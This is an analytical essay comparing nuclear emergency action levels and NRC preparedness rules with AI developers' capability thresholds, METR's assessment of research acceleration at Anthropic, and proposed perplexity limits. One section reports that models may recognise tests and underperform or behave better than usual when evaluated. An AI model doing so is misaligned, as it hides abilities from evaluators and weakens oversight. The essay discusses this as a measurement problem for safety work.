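The industry has already adapted its guide once, for two large passive designs, the AP1000 and the ESBWR. It submitted a draft of the adapted guide, NEI 07-01, in February 2007. According to NEI's *Response to Request for Additional Information*, the NRC asked NEI to identify each design's unique features and justify whether each one needed an EAL. This is a sensible way to begin because it bases the EALs on the reactor's design instead of an old list.

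In October 2008 the NRC staff asked the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) to separate the two designs because the agency had not yet certified the ESBWR. NEI issued Revision 0 of NEI 07-01 in July 2009, and the NRC endorsed it in January 2014 (*Endorsement of NEI 07-01, “Development of Emergency Action Levels for Passive Reactors”*). The process took almost seven years, even though these reactors still have water, metal cladding and a containment.

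### Performance in place of prescribed plans

In November 2023 the NRC created a separate emergency preparedness rule for small and non-water reactors, 10 CFR 50.160. Applicants may follow it or the existing rules. The NRC's *Emergency Preparedness for Small Modular Reactors and Other New Technologies* (2023) explains that the sixteen planning standards are based on decades of research into large reactors. Small plants used to request exemptions from these standards one by one, which gave the public little chance to comment.

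The new rule is "performance-based", so a plant must show in drills that it can, among other things, classify an event, communicate and assess radiation. Each quarter the plant lists its performance objectives, and it keeps the results for two years. It must hold its first exercise in the two years before it receives an operating license or, under a combined license, in the two years before it loads fuel. The rule sets no frequency for later exercises.

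Regulatory Guide 1.242, the NRC's *Performance-Based Emergency Preparedness for Small Modular Reactors, Non-Light-Water Reactors* (2023), offers a formula for measuring performance:

Score (%) = correct opportunities ÷ total opportunities × 100

This is essentially the drill score that large plants already report, and it has the same weaknesses. Applicants also propose their own reference levels for acceptable performance. Drills will also matter because some designers plan to run several modules from one control room with fewer operators than large plants have. A shift manager could be classifying an accident in one module while keeping others running.

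### Who writes the triggers

A plant using the new route still needs emergency classes and EALs. The applicant writes them, explains the technical basis for each threshold, and chooses which of the four standard classes suit the facility. The NRC approves the initial scheme. Later changes go through the same process as at large plants.

The guide includes a sample table with rows for radiation, external hazards, system malfunctions, barriers and judgment. The columns for the threshold and its basis are blank. The third barrier is a "containment or confinement function", which allows for a building that vents.

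Applicants must also consider hazards from nearby facilities. For example, a reactor might supply heat to a chemical plant, where an accident could stop the reactor's staff from carrying out the emergency plan. The reactor may then need an EAL for an event at the chemical plant, even though the NRC does not regulate that plant.

The fifteen-minute limit on declarations does not automatically apply to small and advanced reactors. The eCFR's current *Emergency preparedness for small modular reactors, non-light-water reactors* requires a plant to "assess, classify, monitor, and repair" malfunctions but sets no limit in minutes. The guide calls only for accurate and timely classification. A longer limit may be reasonable for a reactor that takes a day to overheat, but compliance with a fixed number would be easier to inspect.

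### How projected dose sets the zone

In place of the fixed 10-mile zone, the NRC rule includes an area in a new plant's zone only if it meets both of these tests:

- A person there could receive more than 1 rem over 96 hours, taking into account how likely the accident is, what it releases, when it releases it and the weather.
- People there need protective measures that officials have chosen in advance and can start promptly.

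Power alone makes a large difference. Suppose a 3,000-megawatt reactor needs a 10-mile zone, and a 200-megawatt reactor releases the same share of its radioactive material in the same weather. The dose at any distance is then one-fifteenth as high. Under the EPA's crude distance rule, the smaller reactor would need a zone of

R = 10 miles ÷ 15^(1/y)

With the rule's values for y, that gives about 2.6 miles in turbulent air, 1.6 in average conditions and 0.7 on a calm night. A reactor's smaller size therefore justifies a much smaller zone, but a zone that stops at the site fence usually needs a further argument that less radioactive material will escape, or that it will escape slowly.

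The guide's dose calculation assumes that no one evacuates or shelters. Applicants may leave out very unlikely accidents, but they have to consider the uncertainty in how often each accident is estimated to happen. With a cutoff of once in 10 million years, for example, an accident expected once in 20 million years might still count if the upper end of the estimate were once in 2 million years. Applicants should also check the excluded accidents for "cliff edge effects", where a slightly less likely accident has far worse consequences.

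The second test is whether there is enough time to protect people without prompt, preplanned measures. The NRC assumes there isn't unless the applicant shows otherwise. Its example of enough time comes from a 1988 analysis of low-power testing at large reactors, which allowed 10 hours between the start of an accident and a major release. But officials can use those hours only if the plant recognizes the accident and calls them, which took almost 11 hours at Davis-Besse in 2009. A reactor whose accidents develop slowly and that has no offsite zone depends even more on its EALs, because nobody offsite has a ready-made plan to make up for a late declaration.

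### Clinch River, and what a scheme might contain

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company, argued for a small zone before the new rule existed, when it applied for an early site permit for small reactors at Clinch River, Tennessee. An early site permit lets the NRC review a site before the company commits to a design. An industry council and two policy groups (USNIC, ClearPath, and Third Way, 2019) supported TVA's method, under which the zone could end at the site boundary or at two miles. The NRC staff approved the method.

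TVA had not chosen a reactor, so the permit could settle how to size the zone but not the readings that would trigger each class. Those depend on the instruments and behavior of a particular machine. Here is a partial scheme for an invented 200-megawatt helium-cooled reactor with coated-particle fuel:

| Class | Initiating condition | Possible EAL |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual Event | Fuel particles are failing faster than expected | Radioactivity in the helium above 10 times its usual level |
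| Alert | The coolant system cannot hold its pressure | Helium pressure still falling 15 minutes after the isolation valves should have closed |
| Site Area Emergency | Passive cooling is not working | Vessel temperature above its design limit, or impossible to determine for 2 hours |
| General Emergency | The dose outside the fence could justify evacuation | Projected dose above 1,000 mrem at the site boundary |

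The first EAL requires a "usual level" that nobody can measure until the plant has run for a while. The third gives the crew more time than they would have at a large plant, but it keeps the principle that an unreadable gauge can itself be an emergency. The last comes from the existing guide, because a dose to a person means the same thing whatever reactor caused it. It is also likely to be the slowest to trigger.

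An applicant whose analysis shows that the dose at the site boundary can never reach 1,000 mrem might leave out the General Emergency class. That would simplify the scheme, but the emergency director could not declare a General Emergency if the analysis turned out to be wrong. Keeping the class would add little burden, even if it were never used.

### The dispute over the site boundary

Almost everyone in the debate accepts that a safer reactor can have a smaller zone. The NRC licensed three small reactors with five-mile zones in the 1980s and earlier. *Commissioner Baran's Comments on SECY-22-0001* (2023) reports that FEMA and state agencies were comfortable with zones under 10 miles. They disagree mostly about ending the zone at the plant's fence, which no American commercial nuclear plant had done. If the zone ends there, the NRC requires no dedicated offsite radiation plan, and FEMA makes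 no finding on whether the surrounding area is prepared.

The Commission's majority agreed with the staff that local governments could use their "all-hazards" plans, the general ones they keep for floods, fires and chemical spills. The plant would still have to classify events and recommend protective measures when needed. Industry believed the old zone didn't account for improvements in design. Doug True of the Nuclear Energy Institute, quoted by Utility Dive, said the approach would reflect advanced reactors' "simplified designs and unique characteristics" while protecting the public.

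FEMA did not think all-hazards plans would be adequate. It warned that an "ad hoc approach" would make an uncoordinated response much more likely, and that local governments would be untested without full exercises. New Jersey and an association of state radiation officials had similar concerns. The NRC's own Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards recommended keeping FEMA involved however far the zone extended. Beyond Nuclear International's *No emergency planning zones for SMRs?* (2020) called the proposed planning "flimsy by comparison" with planning at existing plants.

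Commissioner Jeff Baran had called the original proposal "a radical departure from more than 40 years of radiological emergency planning". In April 2023 he voted to approve the final rule only with changes. He wanted the NRC, FEMA and the host state to find in writing that the offsite response would be adequate before any commercial plant's zone could end at the fence. He also wanted to replace the "and" between the two zone tests with "or":

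| Could the dose outside the fence exceed 1 rem? | Are prompt, preplanned measures necessary? | Offsite zone under the rule | Offsite zone under Baran's wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | No |
| Yes | No, the release would be slow | No | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Commission kept "and" and did not require the written finding. Baran also wanted the rule to cover accidents in several modules at once, which the guide tells applicants to consider but the regulation does not mention. The omission matters because the 1,000-megawatt limit applies to each module, so four of the largest would together hold more radioactive material than the reactor at Three Mile Island.

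FEMA had the better argument about emergency planning zones that end at the site boundary. The NRC's own two-site study favored a formal program over an improvised response. That is a reason to want some evidence that the local response would work, though it does not show that a small reactor needs a 10-mile planning zone. The written finding Baran proposed would have provided that evidence without imposing a fixed distance.

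The new rule also dropped the 50-mile zone for contaminated food. The NRC cited successful recalls of spinach and eggs, and FEMA replied that people had already fallen ill or died before those recalls. The comparison may be unfair to the NRC's position, since plant operators know when they have released radioactive material, whereas health officials often learn that spinach is contaminated after people get sick. But the recalls are still poor evidence that authorities can stop contaminated food before anyone eats it.

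### The 2026 rules and proposals

On March 30, 2026, the NRC published Part 53, a licensing framework for reactors of any technology. Applicants who use it can follow section 50.160, which the agency amended the same day. The section now covers reactors that arrive from the factory with fuel already inside. Their first emergency exercise must take place in the two years before workers are due to start removing the features that prevent a chain reaction.

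A separate proposal on May 1 covers microreactors (very small reactors) and other reactors with similar risks. On July 16 the NRC published its proposal to make performance-based emergency planning available to all reactor types. Neither rule was final on September 1, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). The NRC expected to finish the microreactor rule on January 26, 2027, and the broader rule on February 26.

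The NRC left large reactors out of section 50.160 in 2023 because they already had a working framework and their owners had shown no clear interest in changing it. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, now says that the July proposal removes "rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". If the final rule opened section 50.160 to large plants without adding the fifteen-minute limit, the limit would no longer apply to plants that switched. That would be a serious loss, because accidents at large plants can still develop quickly.

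Outside review may also shrink. The same timeline lists a rule planned for September 30 titled "Rescission of Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Functions". That committee wanted FEMA to stay involved. In a comment published by the California Attorney General (2026) on the July proposal, Illinois supported modernization but urged the NRC to keep its oversight, inspection and verification independent.

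### Thresholds for a reactor nobody has run

The thresholds for large reactors improved mostly through surprises in drills and in accidents such as Three Mile Island and Fukushima. A new design has no such history, so its engineers have to rely on calculations and tests of individual parts.

Experience at Fort St. Vrain, a helium-cooled reactor in Colorado, shows what such calculations can miss. Water repeatedly leaked into the helium from the bearings of the helium circulators. During one of these episodes, in June 1984, 6 of the 37 pairs of control rods failed to drop into the core. A list copied from a water-cooled plant would have a threshold for the failed shutdown, but probably none for water leaking into the coolant.

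A few years of trouble-free operation would not settle much. If a type of reactor runs for N reactor-years without a severe accident, the 95% upper limit on the accident rate is about

rate ≤ 3/N

Ten reactors running for ten years without a core melt would give an upper limit of 3% a year on the core melt rate for each reactor. The 1978 study behind the 10-mile zone used a rate of 1 in 20,000 reactor-years. Showing by experience alone that a new design has a lower rate would take 60,000 reactor-years without a core melt, about three times what all the world's power reactors have accumulated.

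The rate therefore has to come from analysis, and under the new rule the same analysis helps determine the zone, the classes and the thresholds. If engineers overlook a type of accident, the plant may have no EAL for it, no emergency class high enough to cover it and no emergency plan for the area beyond the site boundary. The fixed 10-mile zone was crude, but it did not depend on each company's analysis of its own reactor.

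Applicants could reduce this risk by basing some of the lower thresholds on departures from normal operation, as in the first row of the invented scheme. An unexplained rise in moisture or radioactivity would then bring in help even if nobody had predicted the accident behind it. Crews would declare more false alarms in the first years, but an Unusual Event requires only a small response, and each one would help engineers learn what normal operation looks like. The guide already calls for plants to describe an annual review of their EALs with any outside organizations that would respond, so they could tighten or relax the thresholds at each review.

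## How AI capability measurements compare with nuclear indicators

Companies that develop advanced AI models are in much the same position as engineers writing thresholds for a reactor nobody has run. They want to detect a dangerous model before it does any damage, so they set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for extra safeguards. To judge whether a model has reached one, they rely heavily on capability evaluations, which are tests of what the model can do. The test scores serve the same purpose as water level or radiation readings at a nuclear plant.

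### Thresholds for AI that automates AI research

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework with thresholds for several dangers, such as help with making biological weapons. The threshold for AI that does AI research is the best to compare with an EAL, because Anthropic has said it met its version. A company whose models speed up its research could also reach every other threshold sooner.

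Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two ways to meet this threshold. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The other is a "dramatic acceleration", in which the company must "observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities". The company compares this rate with the fastest pace it has sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI, and with the pace it would otherwise expect. Automation must also plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring further acceleration if it continues.

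Doubling the rate of progress here means making two years' progress in one. If progress normally multiplies a model's effective computing power by 9 in a year, doubling the rate would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9).

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) describe similar changes in other terms.

| Company | Threshold for AI research | Who decides |
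|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all research staff, or AI has helped double the pace of progress | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI | High: as useful as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: fully automated research, shown for example by a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group |
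| Google DeepMind | AI has sped up progress substantially beyond historical rates, or could do the work of any Google team that improves AI at a comparable cost | Internal governance bodies |

In nuclear terms, these capability thresholds are initiating conditions without emergency action levels, because they describe a serious situation but don't specify a test result at which someone must act. Google DeepMind comes closest to specifying one. It sets lower "alert thresholds" on its tests to warn that a model may reach the actual capability threshold before the next round of testing. Anthropic writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has reached a threshold.

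Anthropic's policy used to be more definite. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version tied capability levels to required safeguards, and that the company promised to pause if it could not put them in place in time. One of its early tests used tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Models have since gone far beyond that, which helps explain why the company stopped fixing its tests in advance. The February 2026 rewrite calls for a strong argument that the risk is low, a standard much closer to the emergency director's judgment clause than to a gauge reading.

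### Who decides, and by when

At Anthropic, staff draft a risk report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's scaling policy, decide whether its assessment is adequate. They then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. The trust may request an outside review but had not done so for the August 2026 report, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

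A nuclear plant also declares its own emergencies and has a similar conflict of interest. However, its shift manager applies thresholds the NRC approved, while Anthropic's executives apply a policy that the company wrote and can amend.

The deadlines differ in length and in what starts them. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and if it determines that an unreleased model poses significantly greater risks from automated research, it has 30 days from that determination to publish an analysis. A nuclear plant's deadline runs from the first indication, so the plant can't gain time by taking longer to decide.

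### Anthropic's threshold, July to November 2026

The best-documented attempt to apply one of these thresholds took place over four months in 2026 and involved METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and a series of prospectuses that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the wording of the filings.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
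| July 15 | Last day that Anthropic's August risk report covers |
| August 14 | The report says AI has not yet doubled the pace of progress |
| August 12 to October 29 | METR staff study internal data and interview researchers |
| October 26 | The first prospectus warns that Anthropic may not identify a significant acceleration until after it has occurred |
| November 2 | The company adds that this has already happened to it, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
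| November 5 | METR estimates that progress is about twice as fast as before |
| November 9 | Anthropic's documentation for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, says that this model does not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| November 10 | Anthropic says that it has met the threshold |

The last two entries are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about the pace of research across models. The November 10 filing bases the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what the company had observed from current models.

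METR's team amounted to about two and a half full-time people and held some fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Its main public measurement used AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many tests. The calculation is a ratio of two slopes:

acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 ÷ points gained per year before

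METR estimated 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how difficult the tests are, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

The choice of baseline matters just as much. Anthropic had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which may make the later rise look larger. If its normal pace were 20% higher than the measured baseline, the ratio would drop from 1.9 to about 1.6.

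Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. They had evidence beyond the index, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including forecasts for future models. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other developers go faster.

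The concern is real, because publishing a recipe for faster AI research might create the danger the threshold is meant to detect. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The redactions affect the November decision most, because a forecast is the only evidence that could show whether it was correct to judge a threshold met on the basis of an expectation.

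It is still sensible to make a declaration based on what is expected, because by the time test scores show that research has sped up, the research behind them is months old. A nuclear emergency director may also act on an imminent event, but only looks a short time ahead, and inspectors can later check the readings used for the decision. Anthropic's filing doesn't specify which models it refers to, how much acceleration Anthropic expects, or when.

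The decision may also have been late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it "plausible" that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, 118 days before the announcement. One figure in the private version of the August report implied an acceleration of 1.97, and Anthropic wrote there that the overall acceleration might exceed 2. Most of the researchers involved, at both organizations, leaned toward thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold.

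### One meaning for every observer

Two nuclear plants that use the same guide should classify the same event in the same way. Readers of Anthropic's threshold have not agreed in this way on whether it was crossed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compared the policy with METR's public report and judged on November 6 that the company had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Anthropic made its own announcement four days later, based on expectations about the future.

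Some of the disagreement comes from the wording, since "plausible", "substantially" and "seems likely" are all open to interpretation. The February text was even less clear. According to Anthropic (2026), readers pointed out that it could refer either to twice the progress in capabilities or to twice the productivity of researchers. The company chose the first meaning in April. The two meanings differ greatly because research also depends on computing power, which does not double when people work twice as fast.

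Test scores can be ambiguous too, even when they look exact. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments that people can solve. In November 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation behind it, verified that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% using a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, the same model scored 70.3%, below the 79% that Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gives for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Whether GPT-6.2 Astra met a 90% threshold would therefore depend on the software around the model.

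For a dangerous ability, the higher figure is probably the right one, because an attacker would also adapt the setup. Developers can get too low a figure if they don't test thoroughly. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or picking the best of several attempts.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) found a similar gap on questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets five answers in a row right only 86% of the time. The paper argues that ordinary tests measure a model's best performance and hide its worst. Best performance matters more for a weapons threshold, since one success may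 be enough, while worst performance matters more for deciding whether a model can run a laboratory unattended. A threshold needs to specify which it uses, because the same model could meet it on one measure and miss it on the other.

### Continuous readings

A control room gauge shows the water level continuously, while AI developers mostly test at intervals and publish assessments even less often. An ability that appeared in an Anthropic model on July 16, 2026, the day after the cutoff for the August report, might not be in a regular risk report until February 2027, unless it triggered a separate analysis.

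The lack of continuous readings matters less for AI models than it would for reactors, because a finished model's abilities change mainly when the company trains it further or gives it better tools. A test at each of those points could replace a continuous reading. The harder problem is that the models that matter most may be ones the company hasn't released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the estimate of acceleration rises from about 1.7 to 1.9 when it includes recent unreleased models. Outsiders who tracked only public releases would have had an outdated estimate.

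The pace of research changes continuously, and companies have some ongoing measures of it, such as staff usage and training results. Nobody has published a threshold on any of these measures at which a company must act.

### Staying within the instrument's range

The nuclear guide requires a threshold to lie within an instrument's calibrated range and rules out "off-scale high" as a threshold. Many AI tests now give scores at or near the top of their range. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the report, notes that the company's best task-based tests of AI research have saturated, meaning that models score near the top and the tests can no longer measure improvement. Anthropic still concluded that it had not met the threshold, but added that "we are less confident in this assessment", according to SiliconANGLE.

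METR has run into the same limit. One of its measures, the time horizon, is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, METR could say only that the time horizon was at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. A threshold of 10 or 50 hours would fall inside that interval. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such abilities were also getting harder to measure.

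AI capability tests now become outdated quickly. When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, the best models scored under 1%, and eight months later one had a perfect score. An AI test may be useful for less time than the NRC takes to approve a license amendment. Reactor coolant, by contrast, will boil at the same temperature in twenty years, so engineers can improve a threshold over several revisions of the guide.

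### Independent channels

Nuclear crews check a gauge against others that measure the same thing in different ways. The evidence on AI research comes from test scores, interviews, staff surveys and experiments, but each has a weakness that the others don't fully make up for.

- **Staff estimates.** In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. It had been just as doubtful about an earlier staff survey. METR (2026) criticized the survey's sample size and framing, and found that the February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion.
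- **Controlled experiments.** The obvious way to measure a speed-up is to have people do some tasks with AI and others without. METR (2026) tried this with software developers, but more and more of them declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who remained probably gained less from it, so the result was likely too low. The better the tools get, the harder it is to find a comparison group.
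- **Other companies' models.** With models from all developers included, the index gives an acceleration of 1.4. This could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that it tunes its models less closely to the tests than its competitors do.

Most of this evidence also comes from one company. METR formed its own judgment, but it worked from Anthropic's records and did not try the unreleased models itself. Like a second engineer reading the same gauge, METR could catch a misinterpretation but not a fault in the underlying measurements.

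### From a reading to a harm

The calculation that converts a nuclear plant's radiation monitor reading into a dose at the site boundary may be off by a factor of ten in some weather, but engineers can test the physics of each step separately.

The equivalent steps for AI research run from faster work to better models, and from there to damage in the world. Cotra worked through the first part. To double the overall pace through better software alone, improvements in algorithms would have to come perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast, since computing power also contributes. Those improvements in turn depend on researchers' labor and on computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model,

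m = u^α

Here m is how many times faster the improvements come, u is how many times more labor the researchers effectively supply, and α is the weight of labor. If labor and experiments matter equally, α is ½ and u is m squared, which is 4 to 9 when m is 2 to 3. Cotra then raised the estimate to about 10, because the easiest discoveries are made first.

That is close to the staff's own figure of 12, but the result depends heavily on α, which nobody has measured well. The first step gives 8 to 27 if α is ⅓ and about 3 to 5 if it is ⅔. Kwa, also at METR, tried to infer the speed-up from the code Anthropic produces and noted that colleagues disagreed with the assumptions.

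There is no formula for the last step, from faster research to harm. METR thought that Anthropic might have crossed the threshold by July, but also agreed that the risk of catastrophe from its models at that time was low. These judgments are compatible because the threshold is an early warning. A crew that declares a General Emergency knows roughly what dose people might receive, but there is no comparable estimate of the harm that doubling the pace of research might cause.

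### Models that recognize a test

AI models may behave differently when they are being tested, whereas a reactor core behaves the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs than before that the model can tell when it is being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation that such awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe", and the company's policy warns that AI may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing".

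A model that recognizes a test could perform worse on it than it would elsewhere, which would hide a dangerous ability, or it could behave better than usual. Even if this is uncommon, it is a problem for a fixed threshold because a low score could mean either low ability or low effort. Repeating the test won't show which it is if the cause is the same each time.

Measures of what models have already done at work are less exposed to this. A model could hardly hide a speedup in research, because the improved models would exist. This is a good reason to base a threshold on the pace of research, even though the pace is slower to measure and harder to attribute to AI.

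### A test with a plain result

Fixed thresholds are better suited to cyberattack capability. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, builds simulated company networks and records whether a model can break into them. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over the institute's hardest network, unaided, in every run they completed. Staff had hardened the network and had not deliberately left a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

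This test has several of the qualities of a good EAL. Observers can agree on the result because the model either controls the network or doesn't. The test comes from outside the company. The result is also fairly directly connected to harm, because people attack real companies' networks. The institute said it supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber risk, which is OpenAI's highest level.

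The December result may overstate what the models could do against a company watching for attacks, because the developers had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result also came with little warning. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded, so the success rate went from never to always with nothing in between. Easier networks can serve as the lower emergency classes. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network, which gave about eight months' notice of the December result. Models have now beaten the hardest network as well, so the institute needs a harder one to measure anything higher.

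### Nuclear gauges fail too

Holding AI measurements strictly to the standard of nuclear instruments as the guide describes them would be unfair, because real instruments have often been wrong, as at Three Mile Island and Fukushima. An estimate of 1.9 when the true value is 1.5 is accurate compared with Vogtle's monitor thresholds. Some nuclear thresholds also started out vague, and the industry has had more than forty years to improve them, while Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023.

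The nuclear industry had a way to find out afterward what had gone wrong. Investigators could explain why the Fukushima gauges had stuck, and NRC staff caught one of Vogtle's errors by reading the company's application. Someone outside Anthropic might find a similar mistake in its forecast of acceleration, but they would need to see the forecast first.

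## What an AI emergency action level would have to specify

Anthropic's policy describes a dangerous rate of progress but does not name the measurement that would show it. A nuclear plant's threshold for losing grid power specifies the measurement and nine other details in advance. The table lists all ten alongside one possible version for AI research.

| Part | Nuclear plant that loses grid power | AI company whose research speeds up |
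|---|---|---|
| Initiating condition | Safety equipment depends on the plant's own generators | Models are improving much faster than before |
| Observable | No offsite AC power at the emergency buses | Points gained on an agreed index of tests, compared with a fixed earlier period |
| Data source | Control room instruments | Tests of the best model that staff use, released or not |
| Duration | 15 minutes | Two monthly results in a row |
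| Validity check | Related instruments | A second team repeats the tests with another setup |
| Who declares | The emergency director | A named officer, with a deputy on call |
| Deadline | 15 minutes from the first indication | 72 hours from the second result |
| Recipient | State and local authorities, then the NRC | A regulator with staff on duty |
| Action | Ready the operating staff | Give outside evaluators full access |
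| Change control | NRC approval for anything that weakens the plan | Outside approval for any looser threshold |

The rules for changing tests need extra care for AI because the tests go out of date within months. A company allowed to replace its own tests could drop one just as its models began to pass it. Instead, it could run the old and new tests on the same models for a while, then set the new threshold at the score that corresponds to the old one.

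### If-then commitments and risk thresholds

AI policy already has a simpler version of this idea, the if-then commitment. Holden Karnofsky described it in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024): if a model gains a certain ability, the company must have certain safeguards ready, delaying the model if necessary. Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety research, reported that sixteen companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul that year. It also pointed out that if-then commitments rely on accurate evaluations. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, gives the typical condition as a model that could help people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction. Such commitments cover the initiating condition and the action but usually leave the deadline and change control to the company.

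*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, 2024) comes closer to nuclear practice. It proposes that companies state how much risk is too much, use that figure to help set capability thresholds, and then decide mainly by the capability thresholds, because risk is hard to estimate. Nuclear engineers work in the same order when they convert the EPA's dose guide into a monitor reading, although they have a formula for the conversion.

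*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by Charlotte Stix and colleagues at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, proposes three degrees of lost control for emergencies already under way, graded by how severe and how persistent the loss is. Both are easier to judge afterward, so the degrees are closer to the INES scale than to emergency classes.

### OpenAI's proposal for a common limit

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a single number that every company could measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued for perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Developers first train a language model to guess the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge body of text. This stage is called pretraining, and its score is

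loss = −(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ

perplexity = e^loss

Here N is the number of tokens in a test text and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Better predictions mean a lower loss.

Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, gives OpenAI's loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased November model. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the right token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 48% for the November model. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.7, though he doesn't know what they will be. Another drop as large as the one from GPT-6.2 Astra to the November model would bring the loss to 0.703.

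An advantage of measuring loss is that a company can set a threshold without guessing which dangerous ability will appear, much as operators can act on a falling water level without finding the leak.

Pachocki wants companies to promise not to cross a common limit until they reach a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, took up the idea in the company's November 30 post, *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post leaves out where the first limit should be, who would check it and what would happen to a company that broke it.

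A plant that crosses an EAL has to respond, but it hasn't broken a rule. A company that reached OpenAI's proposed limit would have to stop a very expensive project, so it would have a much stronger reason to distort the measurement than the plant does.

Even an honest company could report a misleading loss. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two equally good models read the same passage and each has a total loss of 950. The one that splits the passage into 1,250 tokens has a loss of 0.76 per token, while the one that splits it into 1,500 has a loss of 0.63 and appears to have gone past Pachocki's range. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would fix this. An outside body could also provide one test text for all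 companies, as Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) suggested in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*.

### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He called loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own figures, but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

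Loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which developers reward it for solving problems. The figures below come from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of the article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The index is AECI, the combined test score that METR used in its assessment of Anthropic.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
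|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

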